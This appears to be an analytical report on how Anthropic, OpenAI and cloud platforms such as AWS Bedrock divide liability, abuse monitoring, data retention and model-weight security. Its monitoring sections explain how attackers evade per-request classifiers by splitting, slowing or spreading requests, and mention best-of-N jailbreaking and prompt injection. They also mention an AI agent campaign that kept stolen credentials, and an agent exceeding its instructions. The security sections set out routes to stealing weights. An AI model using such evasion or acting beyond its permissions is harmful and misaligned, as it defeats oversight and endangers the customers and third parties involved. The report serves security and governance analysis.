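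Anthropic sells Claude on Bedrock, although AWS runs the model and sends the invoice. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces Anthropic's terms for the service, dated 18 August 2025 and still in place in early June 2026. The firm using Claude must follow Anthropic's usage policy, judge whether each answer suits its purpose, and warn its own users to check factual claims. Anthropic warrants only that it has authority to sign the contract and that signing breaks none of its corporate rules. In these terms, neither company promises the firm that Claude has passed any particular safety test.

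AWS may suspend a customer as soon as it gives notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use, or an end user's, creates a security risk, could expose AWS to liability or could be fraudulent. It may also do so for a material breach of the agreement. Anthropic may suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is violating its usage policy, and accepts no liability for data or profits lost as a result. The firm must itself cut off a nurse's account at once if it learns that the account is being used in breach of the AWS agreement.

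Anthropic has no access to the accounts in which AWS runs Claude, so it would presumably need AWS to suspend access. Anthropic's terms include no procedure for this. They appear to be based on the contract for its direct service, since they refer to customers' use of "Anthropic API keys", while the firm signs in with AWS credentials.

An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims. AWS defends customers against claims that the output of listed AI services infringes someone's intellectual property, and it sets no cap on what it will pay. In May, the list included Amazon's own models and applications but no third-party models. AWS added three more of its own services in August, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). For Claude, customers must rely on Anthropic's indemnity, which covers intellectual property claims, including those about the data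 used to train the model.

Neither of these indemnities would cover the firm against a claim by a patient harmed by a wrong dose. The firm's own indemnity to AWS is much wider. The firm must cover AWS's losses from any third party's claim about the firm's use of the services, and the agreement's cap on damages does not limit this obligation. The firm must also cover Anthropic for claims about the firm's inputs or its violations of the usage policy.

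**Liability limits.** For most other claims, the contracts cap what the companies can owe. The caps differ a great deal between developers on the same platform. The last column shows the most a customer spending $5,000 a month on the service could recover.

| Terms | Limit on liability | Maximum for this customer |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Customer Agreement | 12 months' fees for the service concerned | $60,000 |
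| Anthropic, for Claude | 12 months' fees | $60,000 |
| Stability AI | The greater of $10,000 and 12 months' fees | $60,000 |
| Mistral, proprietary models | The lower of €10,000 and four months' payments | €10,000 |
| Mistral, open-source models | The lower of €1,000 and one month's payment | €1,000 |

AWS also excludes the value of the customer's content and lost profits, and Anthropic excludes lost data. A customer that switches from Claude to a Mistral model in the Bedrock menu may not notice that it has given up most of its possible compensation.

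### Who holds each duty?

For Claude on Bedrock, the contracts and CoSAI's framework together produce the following division.

| Duty | Anthropic | AWS | The software firm | Does anyone clearly hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Tests the model, under CoSAI's scheme | Makes no promise in these terms | Tests the model for its own purpose | In part: nobody promises the firm a result |
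| Safeguards in the model | Builds them | Supports them, under CoSAI's scheme | No duty | Yes, Anthropic |
| Filters around the model | Accountable, under CoSAI's scheme | Supplies Guardrails | Decides whether to use Guardrails | **No** |
| Permissions | No duty | Supplies the permission system | Sets the permissions | Yes, the firm |
| Application design | No duty | Supplies tools | Designs and tests the application | Yes, the firm |
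| Monitoring for misuse | May ask the firm about its use | May run automated detection | Must cut off end users it knows are breaking the rules | **No** |
| Incident response | Discloses flaws in the model, under CoSAI's scheme | Reports platform incidents, under CoSAI's scheme | Keeps a response plan | **Not when an incident crosses layers** |

A general framework can conflict with how a particular product works. CoSAI makes the model's developer accountable for content filtering and gives the platform a supporting role. But on Bedrock, Anthropic can't see the firm's prompts, and the firm chooses whether to switch on AWS's filter. If the firm leaves it off, Anthropic can compensate only through the model's training.

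Filters can also block legitimate work. AWS warns that safety mechanisms can't distinguish malicious intent from real need, and gives the example of a healthcare provider processing notes from a crisis intervention. The firm would then have to find out whether Anthropic's rules or the firm's own settings caused the block. AWS recommends checking the developer's policies first.

On monitoring, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that Bedrock "may use" automated systems to detect violations, as do the Service Terms. This wording gives AWS permission to look for misuse and gives the firm no right to insist on it. (What AWS and the developers do in practice is the subject of the next section.)

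The firm, AWS and Anthropic each have a role in incident response, but none clearly leads it. The firm must have a plan and can switch off its own application. Only AWS can inspect the accounts where Claude runs, and only Anthropic can retrain the model. The contract terms described above do not oblige AWS and Anthropic to investigate a failure together at the firm's request.

Responsibilities are divided differently on other clouds. Microsoft counts built-in filtering as part of the platform for OpenAI's models on Azure, so a customer there starts with a filter that a Bedrock customer has to set up. For Claude in Foundry, Anthropic fills most of the roles that AWS fills on Bedrock. On Google Cloud, customers choose between Google-managed and Anthropic-managed versions of Claude, and that choice determines which company they must call when the service fails. In all these cases, the customer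 is still responsible for permissions and application design.

### An agent deletes patient records

The division becomes harder to apply when a model can act as well as write. In April 2026, AWS and OpenAI introduced Bedrock Managed Agents, which combines OpenAI's models with OpenAI's *agent harness*, the software that gives a model tools, stores its memory of a task and carries out the steps it chooses. *Bedrock Managed Agents Powered by OpenAI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the harness runs inside AWS, along with the agent's memory and identity management. AWS gives each agent its own identity with defined permissions, and Amazon says the service logs every action.

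Suppose the hospital software firm builds an agent that removes duplicate patient records overnight. One morning, staff find that it has deleted 400 records belonging to different patients with similar names. The log shows which commands the agent gave and when, but it may not show why. At least four explanations are possible.

1. **The model made a mistake.** It treated two patients as one. OpenAI trained the model and, under CoSAI's scheme, is accountable for its safety. But the firm designed an application in which a single misjudgement could delete a record without any check.
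2. **The harness lost an instruction.** The firm had told the agent to ask for approval before deleting more than 20 records, and the harness dropped this rule when it shortened its memory of a long task. CoSAI gives the supplier of agent software the main responsibility for safety controls on tools. Its description of that role includes both the maker of the software and the provider of the system that runs it, so it fits OpenAI and AWS equally well.
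3. **The runtime failed.** AWS's system repeated commands that the agent had given once. This is a fault in the infrastructure and falls to AWS.
4. **The permissions were too broad.** The firm let the agent delete records when permission to mark them as duplicates would have been enough. This is the firm's mistake. For a separate product, AgentCore, AWS describes a way to pass the end user's identity through the agent, so that its tools work with that user's limited credentials.

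More than one explanation may be true, because serious damage can require both broad permissions and another failure, such as a model's mistake. The same mistake does little damage if the agent can only mark records.

The contracts divide responsibility less evenly than this list does. The Responsible AI Policy makes the firm and its end users responsible for actions taken through their use of the service. Under the Customer Agreement, the firm should have had a backup. Its best argument against AWS is that AWS promised reasonable measures against accidental loss of content. That argument might help if the runtime failed, but it would be much weaker if the model confused two patients.

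If restoring the records costs $300,000 and the firm paid AWS $60,000 for the service in the previous year, AWS would owe at most $60,000 even if it were at fault. It would owe nothing for the value of the records themselves. If a hospital sued AWS over the loss, the firm would have to cover AWS's costs. A claim against OpenAI would depend on a further document, the end user licence that AWS lists for each model. AWS's *GPT-5.5*, for example, lists one for a model that reached Bedrock on 1 June 2026.

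The firm should arguably bear most of this loss, because it alone knew how valuable the records were, and it could have prevented most of the harm cheaply with a backup and a narrower permission. The case for holding it responsible for the lost instruction is much weaker, because it could not inspect or repair the harness. CoSAI recommends that organisations demand contract clauses on accountability from suppliers of L5 agents, the most independent kind. An agent that cleans one database overnight would probably rank one level below, at L4, so the recommendation would not apply to the firm.

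### Do written divisions help when something fails?

AI failures often involve several layers, and a table of duties can give each party a reason to blame another. CoSAI gives the example of an attacker who hides instructions in a message and tricks a customer-service chatbot into revealing personal data. The model's developer blames the configuration, the cloud company blames its customer, and the application team blames the model's limits.

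According to CoSAI, each party may have failed separately. The developer should have documented the model's known weaknesses, the platform should have kept customers' systems apart, the application team should have restricted the chatbot's access to the database, and the organisation should have classified the data. Investigators can then check each control without having to find a single culprit. ISACA, a professional association for IT governance, likewise argues that a written division of responsibilities reduces ambiguity.

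The agent case partly supports this reply. Without a list of roles, the firm might never have noticed that two companies could each think the other was responsible for the harness. But neither CoSAI nor ISACA offers evidence that a written division has shortened a real dispute or prevented a harm. CoSAI claims that it speeds up suppliers' responses and ends finger-pointing, but gives no measurements.

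A customer that finds a gap may also be unable to close it. Under CoSAI's timetable, organisations add responsibility tables to their contracts with suppliers in the first month of implementation. But under the standard AWS agreement, terms that a customer puts in an order or a letter do not bind AWS, and AWS can change the agreement by posting a new version on its website. A large hospital group might negotiate its own contract, but a small software firm probably can't.

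The small firm can still follow another of CoSAI's recommendations by rehearsing an incident with its suppliers. It could ask AWS whom to call at night if OpenAI's software misbehaves on AWS's runtime, and whether that person has the authority to stop the agent.

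## Who watches for misuse, and who may read the data?

The contracts permit AWS to look for misuse on Bedrock but don't require it to. AWS's practice changed several times between June and November 2026 because customers and developers want incompatible things. *Abuse monitoring* means examining requests, answers or account activity for violations of a usage policy, and some violations show up only in records that cover days or weeks. But banks, hospitals and law firms often want *zero data retention* (ZDR), meaning the supplier stores no prompts or answers after processing them.

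### Why checking each request is not enough

A classifier can score a request as it arrives, block it if plainly harmful, and store nothing. Attackers can get past such a check by spreading their work across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of *best-of-N jailbreaking*, in which an attacker rewords the same prompt hundreds of times, hoping that one version gets past the safeguards. Larger campaigns are also hard to recognise from a single request. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic described an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

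An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on linking requests. Suppose the odds that an account belongs to an attacker are 1 to 100,000 before anyone looks at what it sends. Suppose also that each request is slightly suspicious, in that an attacker is 1.5 times as likely as an ordinary customer to send it. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method of updating a probability on new evidence, each such request multiplies the odds by 1.5. After *n* linked requests:

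odds of an attacker = 1.5ⁿ / 100,000

For 30 requests, 1.5³⁰ is about 192,000, so the odds are 1.92 to 1. That is a probability of 1.92 / 2.92, or about 66 per cent.

| Linked requests | Odds multiplied by | Probability of an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.0015% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 0.0076% |
| 10 | 58 | 0.058% |
| 20 | 3,325 | 3.2% |
| 30 | 192,000 | 66% |

If an attacker spreads the same 30 requests over six accounts that nobody links, the probability that any one of them belongs to an attacker, judged from its own record, stays below 0.01 per cent. A monitor that investigated every account at that level would examine about 13,000 innocent customers for each attacker. An attacker can also send the requests slowly. At one every two days, a 30-day record holds only 15, and the probability stays at about 0.4 per cent.

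The calculation assumes that the requests are independent pieces of evidence once we know whether the account belongs to an attacker, but the evidence from real requests overlaps. A security tester on a legitimate job may send 30 suspicious requests for one innocent reason, and multiplying by 1.5 for each request would then exaggerate the danger. If the 30 requests held only as much information as ten independent ones, the probability would be 0.058 per cent.

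Even at 66 per cent, about one flagged account in three is innocent. Someone therefore needs to read the text before closing an account, and many customers object to this review even more than to the storage of their data.

### How Bedrock's rules changed

In early June 2026, AWS ran automated classifiers over Bedrock traffic, did not store prompts or answers, and allowed no human review. It could give developers measurements from its classifiers, but not the text of prompts or answers. These limits were the reason many regulated customers used Bedrock.

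Claude Fable 5 became an exception to that rule on 9 June. To use it, customers had to choose the `provider_data_share` setting, which allowed AWS to keep their prompts and answers and share them with Anthropic. AWS said Anthropic required 30 days' retention and human review, and warned customers that their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". The June version of AWS's *Data retention* applied the same condition to Mythos 5.

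Anthropic had been considering such a change since at least April, when, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it completed an internal report on how new retention policies could improve its safeguards. But customers had little warning. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that the setting went live in the same minute as the models. AWS also logged changes to the setting under a different name from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a customer's security tools could miss them.

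Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher quoted by InfoQ, argued that Bedrock's whole value had been its neutral position between companies and developers. Without that, he wrote, it was "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". Health companies also had a legal problem, however many customers were affected, because American law requires them to have a *business associate agreement* (BAA) with a supplier that handles patient data for them. The hospital software firm could have a BAA with AWS but none with Anthropic that covered Bedrock. InfoQ took some of these reactions from anonymous Reddit comments, which can't show how many customers stayed away.

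AWS withdrew both models on 12 June at Anthropic's request, after a US export-control directive. Over the summer, the two companies published conflicting accounts of where the data went. By late July, Anthropic said that data retained through Bedrock stayed in AWS. At the end of July, AWS's technical reference page *PutAccountDataRetention* still listed `provider_data_share` and no setting for review by AWS alone.

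AWS resolved the conflict on 1 September, when it launched Fable 5.1 with a setting called `aws_review`. Under this setting, AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days, Amazon's staff may review them, and Anthropic doesn't receive them. A day later, the tracker ConductAtlas recorded that AWS had removed from its Service Terms a sentence about transferring customers' content to Anthropic. AWS now says it does not share content with developers "today", which does not rule out that prompts reached Anthropic during the summer.

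| Date in 2026 | Models | What the supplier keeps | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early June | All on Bedrock | No prompts or answers | Nobody |
| 9 June | Fable 5, Mythos 5 | All prompts and answers, up to 30 days | Anthropic |
| 1 September | Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | All prompts and answers, up to 30 days | AWS |
| 23 November, new option for eligible customers | Fable models | Nothing after transfer to the customer's storage | The customer |

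The late-November version of AWS's *Data retention* explains that the settings now form a scale, from `none` through `default` and `aws_review` to `provider_data_share`. A customer's setting is the most it will allow, and each model requires a minimum. Bedrock rejects a request if the customer allows less than the model requires, but allowing more has no extra effect. The hospital firm could therefore allow review in one project that uses Fable and set another to `none` for patient notes, which it would send to the older Claude Opus 4.8. An administrator can also prevent anyone in the organisation from choosing a more permissive setting.

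The sharing permission that customers granted in June remains in force unless they have changed it. Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* shows an account that kept the June setting until its owner changed it on 1 September. AWS treats the old setting as equivalent to its own review and advises customers to move off it, which makes sense because the old permission is broader than the service now needs.

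AWS describes Bedrock as a *zero operator access* service, meaning that its staff should have no access to customers' content. Its rules on abuse make an exception, but it isn't clear how wide that exception is. In early November, AWS said that humans might review Fable traffic that a classifier had flagged. In its late-November documentation, AWS says that it may review "any request" to these models. AWS may also store and review images that its systems identify as apparent child sexual abuse material, whichever model the customer uses.

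The work of review thus moved from developer to platform in under three months, but the developer kept the power to require it. AWS reviews content only for models whose developers require it, and decides on exemptions jointly with them. In October, AWS's *Data retention* directed customers who wanted an exemption for Claude to Anthropic. By late November it directed them to AWS, but eligibility still depended on a programme Anthropic had announced.

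### Covered Models, and a different rule for OpenAI

This policy applies to "Covered Models", which Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines as models that are substantially more capable than earlier generations and pose a higher risk if misused. Anthropic designated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, their 5.1 versions on 31 August and their 5.2 versions on 9 November. Older and less capable Claude models keep their previous terms.

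The policy applies on every platform that offers the model, but which company holds the records depends on the platform. Anthropic holds them for its own API and Claude Platform on AWS, while the cloud company keeps them for Bedrock and Google Cloud. On Microsoft Foundry, customers set retention for a whole Azure subscription, so a customer with zero data retention (ZDR) must create a separate subscription for Covered Models, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Where Anthropic holds the records, its staff cannot read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, and each access is entered in a log they can't alter.

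The companies also describe the retention period differently. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for "at least 30 days" and then deletes them, unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires longer. AWS says "up to 30 days". A customer that promises its own users deletion after exactly 30 days could break that promise under Anthropic's wording.

For OpenAI's main models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days, and analyses it automatically. Eligible customers can ask AWS to keep nothing. The rule excludes four of OpenAI's open-weight models. This is better for privacy, but it could miss an attack like the one in the example above, where each request was only slightly suspicious. If the classifier flagged none of those requests, AWS would store none of them and couldn't link them later. Account activity might still reveal the attack,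 and a sensitive classifier might catch some of the requests, so the rule alone doesn't show that OpenAI's models are less well guarded.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In a report quoted in Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic said its June policy would be unpopular and a risk to its business, especially if competitors did not follow. Competitors did not follow, and OpenAI announced its own zero-retention arrangement in August, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

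On 1 September, Anthropic announced *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* (EFS), which lets eligible customers keep the records in their own cloud storage. A public beta opened on 23 November. Suppose a thief steals a bank employee's credentials for Bedrock and uses Fable to prepare attacks on other companies, a few requests at a time. EFS would handle the case in these steps:

1. **Screening.** Classifiers check each request as it arrives. Each looks harmless, so the model answers.
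2. **Storage.** The prompts and answers go into the bank's own storage, and AWS deletes its temporary copies. The bank holds the encryption keys, decides which of its staff may open the records, and keeps them for 30 days.
3. **Scanning.** Automated software reads the stored records together and looks for signs of serious misuse, such as cyberattacks or stolen credentials.
4. **Alert.** The software creates a *Safety Case*, which gives the type of harm and identifies the suspicious transcripts without quoting them. The bank's security team can then look them up in its own storage. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't open the transcripts.
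5. **Response.** The bank investigates, cancels the stolen credentials and reports back to Anthropic.

According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, Anthropic receives monitoring metadata in the last step, which includes information about the case but not the conversation.

Accounts differ on who runs the scanning software. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a Wells Fargo executive says that Anthropic operates the detection. Engadget also says that Anthropic makes the checks, but it took its account from Metz's article, which describes Anthropic's software as "run by the cloud service". Help Net Security gives the most precise account, saying that who runs the software depends on the route.

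| Route | Where the records sit | Who runs the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock | The customer's storage on AWS | AWS |
| Google Cloud (Google managed) | The customer's storage on Google Cloud | Google |
| Anthropic's API, Claude Platform on AWS, Google Cloud (Anthropic managed) | The customer's storage on AWS or Google Cloud | Presumably Anthropic |
| Microsoft Foundry | Not available when the beta opened | Not available when the beta opened |

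Most of the statements can all be true, because Anthropic writes the software and the company that runs the model usually runs the software too. The Wells Fargo executive may have meant a direct service, or the plan may have changed after September.

Other details remain unclear. Metz reports "occasional 15-minute scans", which could mean scans that last 15 minutes or occur every 15 minutes. Neither reading gives the period a scan covers. In September, Anthropic spoke of a "rolling window" of traffic, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that the company did not give the window's length. Anthropic also had not argued that detection needed exactly 30 days. Both figures matter if an attacker can wait.

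It is also uncertain whether outsiders may ever read the records. Scott DePasquale, who heads a security group whose members include the largest US banks, said that eight members had helped to define "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look", which suggests that such conditions exist. But Help Net Security reported that staff of Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot review the conversations in the beta, and it mentioned no exception.

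EFS gives customers less privacy than ordinary zero data retention, although Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims that both give complete privacy. With ordinary zero data retention, the supplier discards the text, while under EFS a month of prompts and answers remains in storage. The supplier's software reads them, a court might order the customer to produce them, and an intruder might steal them from the customer's systems. EFS does give customers control over which people may read the text, and that may be enough for a law firm with confidential client documents.

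The benefits also depend on the customer's size and business. Anthropic designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100, and doesn't charge for it, though the cloud company bills for storage. In September, Mint's *Anthropic data retention policy changed* noted that the June policy still applied to customers outside the enterprise programme. Until EFS reaches them, eligible customers can use Fable with ordinary ZDR, but only for their own internal work. On Bedrock, this option lasts until 31 December 2026. The hospital software firm sells its product to others, so it would need to agree separate terms with Anthropic. Without them, Amazon staff may read flagged patient notes that the firm sends to Fable.

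The temporary exemption is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument for keeping records. In June, Anthropic said these models were too capable to release without keeping 30 days of data. From September, it let some of its largest customers use them for months while checking each request only in isolation. The best defence of the exemption is that these customers are well-known companies and unlikely attackers, but anyone who steals their credentials also benefits from it.

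### OpenAI's private inference and Azure's exemptions

OpenAI offers ZDR to eligible customers of its most advanced models. Metz reported in November that OpenAI was also running an early test of *private inference*, which would hide prompts and answers from the company while its systems process them. Ordinary ZDR controls only what happens to the text after processing, so customers must trust the supplier not to read or copy it during processing. Private inference would reduce the need for that trust.

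It would also make monitoring harder. A detector could still work if it ran inside the same protected system as the model and sent out only an alert. But it would have to keep some records of earlier requests to link them, which again raises the question of who holds those records. Metz does not report how OpenAI plans to solve this.

Under Microsoft's earlier rules for OpenAI's models on Azure, as of 2025, the company could keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse, and its employees could review suspicious ones. Customers could apply for "modified abuse monitoring", and if Microsoft approved them, it neither stored nor reviewed their content. Amazon's September arrangement resembles Microsoft's standard rule, since in both cases the platform's staff read the content. EFS differs from Microsoft's exemption because an approved customer must still keep the records and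 let software scan them. EFS therefore protects better against attacks that unfold slowly, but it provides somewhat less privacy.

### When the customer is the attacker

EFS works best when the customer is the victim. A bank whose key was stolen wants the attack to stop, and it knows things Anthropic doesn't, such as whether the employee was at work when the requests arrived. The same is true when an AI agent exceeds its instructions and breaks into a database. In both cases, the customer can probably investigate better than someone at Anthropic or AWS.

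If the customer is the attacker, or its managers tolerate the attack, the alert goes to the wrong people. They control access to the evidence, and the alert shows them which transcripts attracted attention, so they can change their methods.

Anthropic would learn little from their report. Suppose the monitoring puts the probability of an attack at 66 per cent and the customer answers that it was a false alarm. An innocent customer and a guilty one would be equally likely to give that answer, so by Bayes' rule the probability stays at 66 per cent. Under the June policy, an Anthropic reviewer could have read the transcripts and raised or lowered that figure substantially.

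Anthropic and the platforms can still act. Classifiers continue to block harmful requests. Anthropic says its usage policy and enforcement systems apply to all traffic from customers on temporary ZDR, and that it may withdraw the arrangement after misuse. AWS can demand information and suspend a customer that doesn't reply. But if either company acted on an EFS alert alone, it might cut off a major customer over an accusation it couldn't check. Repeated alerts would strengthen the case, although a careful attacker might stop after receiving one.

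Separate storage also makes it harder to compare activity across accounts, which was Anthropic's justification for retention. EFS places each customer's records in that customer's own storage, and AWS and Google run their own detectors. If an attacker sends ten of the 30 requests through Bedrock, ten through Google and ten through Anthropic, the probability at each is only 0.058 per cent. Anthropic could compare the alerts from all three, but ten requests at that level would probably not trigger one.

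The strongest argument for EFS is that few attackers will qualify for it. If vetting reduces the prior odds that a customer is an attacker from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million, the probability is still only about 2 per cent after 30 linked requests. A stolen credential then becomes the more likely explanation, so the customer is the right one to alert. The argument depends on how well the companies vet customers (discussed in a later section), and it weakens as EFS spreads to smaller firms.

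Anthropic's announcement gives no detection rate or count of false alarms. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated the system privately, but trials with cooperative companies can't show what happens when a customer lies. An outside team could test this by misusing an eligible account in a controlled exercise and answering every alert with a denial. How long Anthropic or the platform took to suspend the account would show how much they can do without reading the text.

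## Who protects the weights on another company's servers?

Classifiers and abuse monitoring work only while a model runs on servers that its developer or a platform controls, so a thief who copied the weights could run the model elsewhere without them. With Anthropic's strongest models, the thief would also get around the limits on who may use which version. The security blog rud.is (2026) notes that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, so anyone who stole Fable's would also have Mythos.

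### Where the copies are and who can reach them

Every machine that answers requests needs the weights in its memory, so a platform that runs a model in many regions needs copies in many data centres. In February 2026, Anthropic listed Claude Opus 4.6 as available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. It also supplied versions for national security work on AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds.

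A list of the platforms that sell a model doesn't show exactly where copies of its weights are. Some Claude models sold through Microsoft Foundry run on Anthropic's infrastructure, much of which is rented from cloud companies. When Anthropic runs a model, it controls the software and the accounts, but another company may own the building and employ the technicians. On Azure, by contrast, Microsoft's licence covers OpenAI's weights, so Microsoft is entitled to hold them and the main concern is whether it protects them from others.

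An administrator at a cloud company might reach the weights by signing in to a machine, an engineer by changing the software that loads them, and a technician by opening the machine itself. An executive might order any of them to do so, and an outside attacker might bribe them or steal their passwords. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, written for protected computing on its chips, relies on the platform operator to launch machines correctly and keep them available, but says the operator should not see unencrypted weights, the keys to them or decrypted memory.

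Each additional host is another chance for a thief. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of theft is 0.5 per cent at each of two clouds and 5 per cent at a third. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one theft is:

1 − (0.995 × 0.995 × 0.95) = 5.9 per cent

A developer's security depends heavily on its weakest host. Halving the risk there would reduce the total risk to 3.5 per cent, while halving it at both of the safer clouds would reduce the total only to 5.5 per cent.

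### What AWS's protections prevent

Bedrock runs Claude in accounts that Anthropic can't access. This restriction doesn't keep the weights away from AWS, and it means Anthropic can't sign in to check how AWS is protecting them.

Encryption protects weights in storage, so a stolen disk is useless without the key. But a machine must decrypt the weights to run the model, and hardware isolation is meant to protect them while they are decrypted. AWS's Nitro system separates customers' virtual machines from the staff and software that run the underlying hardware. According to AWSInsider (2024), AWS said that no Amazon employee had a way to access these machines or the data that customers send to their AI chips. AWS also set a goal of making AI model weights inaccessible to whoever operates the infrastructure.

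On Bedrock, however, the account belongs to Amazon's Bedrock team. Nitro can keep the weights from the people who run the hardware, but not, by itself, from the team that owns the account. AWS addresses this with *Mantle*, the inference system that now runs all Bedrock models, according to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*.

In AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, published in December 2025, Anthony Liguori, Mantle's lead engineer, describes three main controls. AWS leaves out the usual tools for signing in to a machine, so staff manage Mantle through automated systems. Mantle accepts only software updates that carry a valid digital signature. And the services that handle weights use *attestation*, which works as follows:

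1. When a machine starts, a security chip records a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it loads.
2. The chip signs this record, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.
3. A verifier compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.
4. If they match, the verifier can release the key that decrypts the weights. If they differ, it can withhold the key.

| Protection | What it should prevent | What the developer must still trust |
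|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | Someone reads the weights from a stolen disk | Whoever holds the keys |
| Nitro isolation | Hardware staff or another customer enters the virtual machine | AWS's chips and isolation software, and the team that owns the account |
| No sign-in on Mantle | An administrator logs in and copies the weights | The automated systems that replace the administrator |
| Signed updates | One employee or an intruder installs unapproved software | The people who approve and sign updates |
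| Attestation | A machine runs altered software unnoticed | The verifier, and the approved software itself |

These controls make theft by one dishonest administrator much harder. They are weaker against AWS as a company, because AWS writes and approves the software. An approved update that copied the weights to another server would pass the signature check, and attestation would confirm that the machine was running approved software. AWS already allows its staff to review Fable traffic, which is an exception to zero operator access for customers' prompts. That exception is public and has a safety purpose, but it shows that AWS can create access when it decides to.

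Attestation would protect a developer better if the developer held the decryption key and released it only to software it had inspected. Liguori doesn't say that developers can do this on Mantle. Most of his claims concern customers' data rather than weights, and he doesn't discuss physical attacks. A later AWS post, *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, claims "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights".

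According to a presentation by AWS (2026), an outside security firm, NCC, reviewed the company's claims about Nitro in 2023. AWS has since added attestation for its virtual machines and, in 2026, a component whose isolation of virtual machines it has verified mathematically. NCC's review predates Mantle, so it isn't evidence that Mantle works as described. A proof that virtual machines are isolated wouldn't show that the software inside them is safe.

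### Limiting how fast weights can leave

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed ten controls of its own, including approval by a second employee for access to weights, hourly sign-in for privileged accounts and limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems. The last control works because the weights of a large model take up several terabytes. A thief could copy 2 terabytes in about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. At 10 megabits a second, the same copy would take more than 18 days, which gives the security team time to notice.

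These controls seem designed mainly for systems that Anthropic administers. One, for example, allows only devices managed by Anthropic to sign in to systems containing weights, but Anthropic has no access to AWS's deployment accounts. The list doesn't show which controls the cloud companies apply to their own copies. A limit on network speed also wouldn't stop a technician who physically removed the data.

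### The dispute over Anthropic's security standard

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude. The same day, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that the company was probably breaking its own security commitments. He relied on the version then in force of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a set of voluntary commitments on catastrophic risk.

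For its more dangerous models, the policy set an *ASL-3 Security Standard*, which required strong protection against most attackers who might try to steal weights. It named "corporate espionage teams" among those attackers. Habryka's argument ran as follows:

1. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could have corporate espionage teams, and the policy did not exempt Anthropic's partners.
2. Claude's weights were in many of these companies' ordinary data centres.
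3. With a senior executive's support, such a team could get almost unlimited physical access, for instance by altering entry logs or redirecting a new copy of the model to a different machine.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights.
5. Anthropic was therefore probably not meeting its standard.

Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely. He estimated about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He criticised Anthropic because its practice did not match its promise, but he didn't consider its choice especially reckless.

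Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied in the comments on Habryka's post that Anthropic extended ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including clouds. Habryka asked whether this meant that a cloud company could not extract the weights even with an executive's support. Clinton did not publicly confirm this. According to Habryka, Clinton later pointed to a 14 May 2025 change that excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the standard.

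Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic made the same argument more fully, saying that the policy did not cover the threat Habryka described and that this was a separate issue from how secure the cloud partners were. Clinton could therefore be right that the standard applied on every cloud, even if it didn't require protection from everyone who worked for the cloud companies.

Karnofsky and Habryka then disagreed about who counts as an insider. The policy defined sophisticated insiders as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. Karnofsky thought this naturally included people at partner companies, and cited a US government definition of insider threats. Habryka thought it meant Anthropic's employees and perhaps its contractors. He estimated that Karnofsky's definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he had expected 50 to 100.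 Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorised access to the weights, but Habryka answered that the policy referred to access to the systems, which is broader.

The text favours Habryka's view on this point. The definition is in a footnote to the words "internal employees", and the change history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the "relatively small number of employees" capable of theft as the reason for the May exclusion. Neither passage mentions cloud companies' staff.

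Another exclusion may give Anthropic a better defence. The 2025 policy excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that could develop new attacks using *zero-days*, flaws unknown to the software's maker. Habryka objected that a cloud company wouldn't need such an attack, and that more than ten organisations would qualify if Amazon and Google did. But the exclusion depended on what a group could do, not the method it used. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would be obvious candidates for a list of ten. The policy's stated reason for the exclusion, that the model would not greatly increase these groups' ability to do harm, also fits the three companies fairly well.

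The policy also required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment. This requirement supports Clinton's statement that clouds received no exemption. Such a document might have settled whether a cloud company's staff could extract the weights, a question the public exchange left unresolved.

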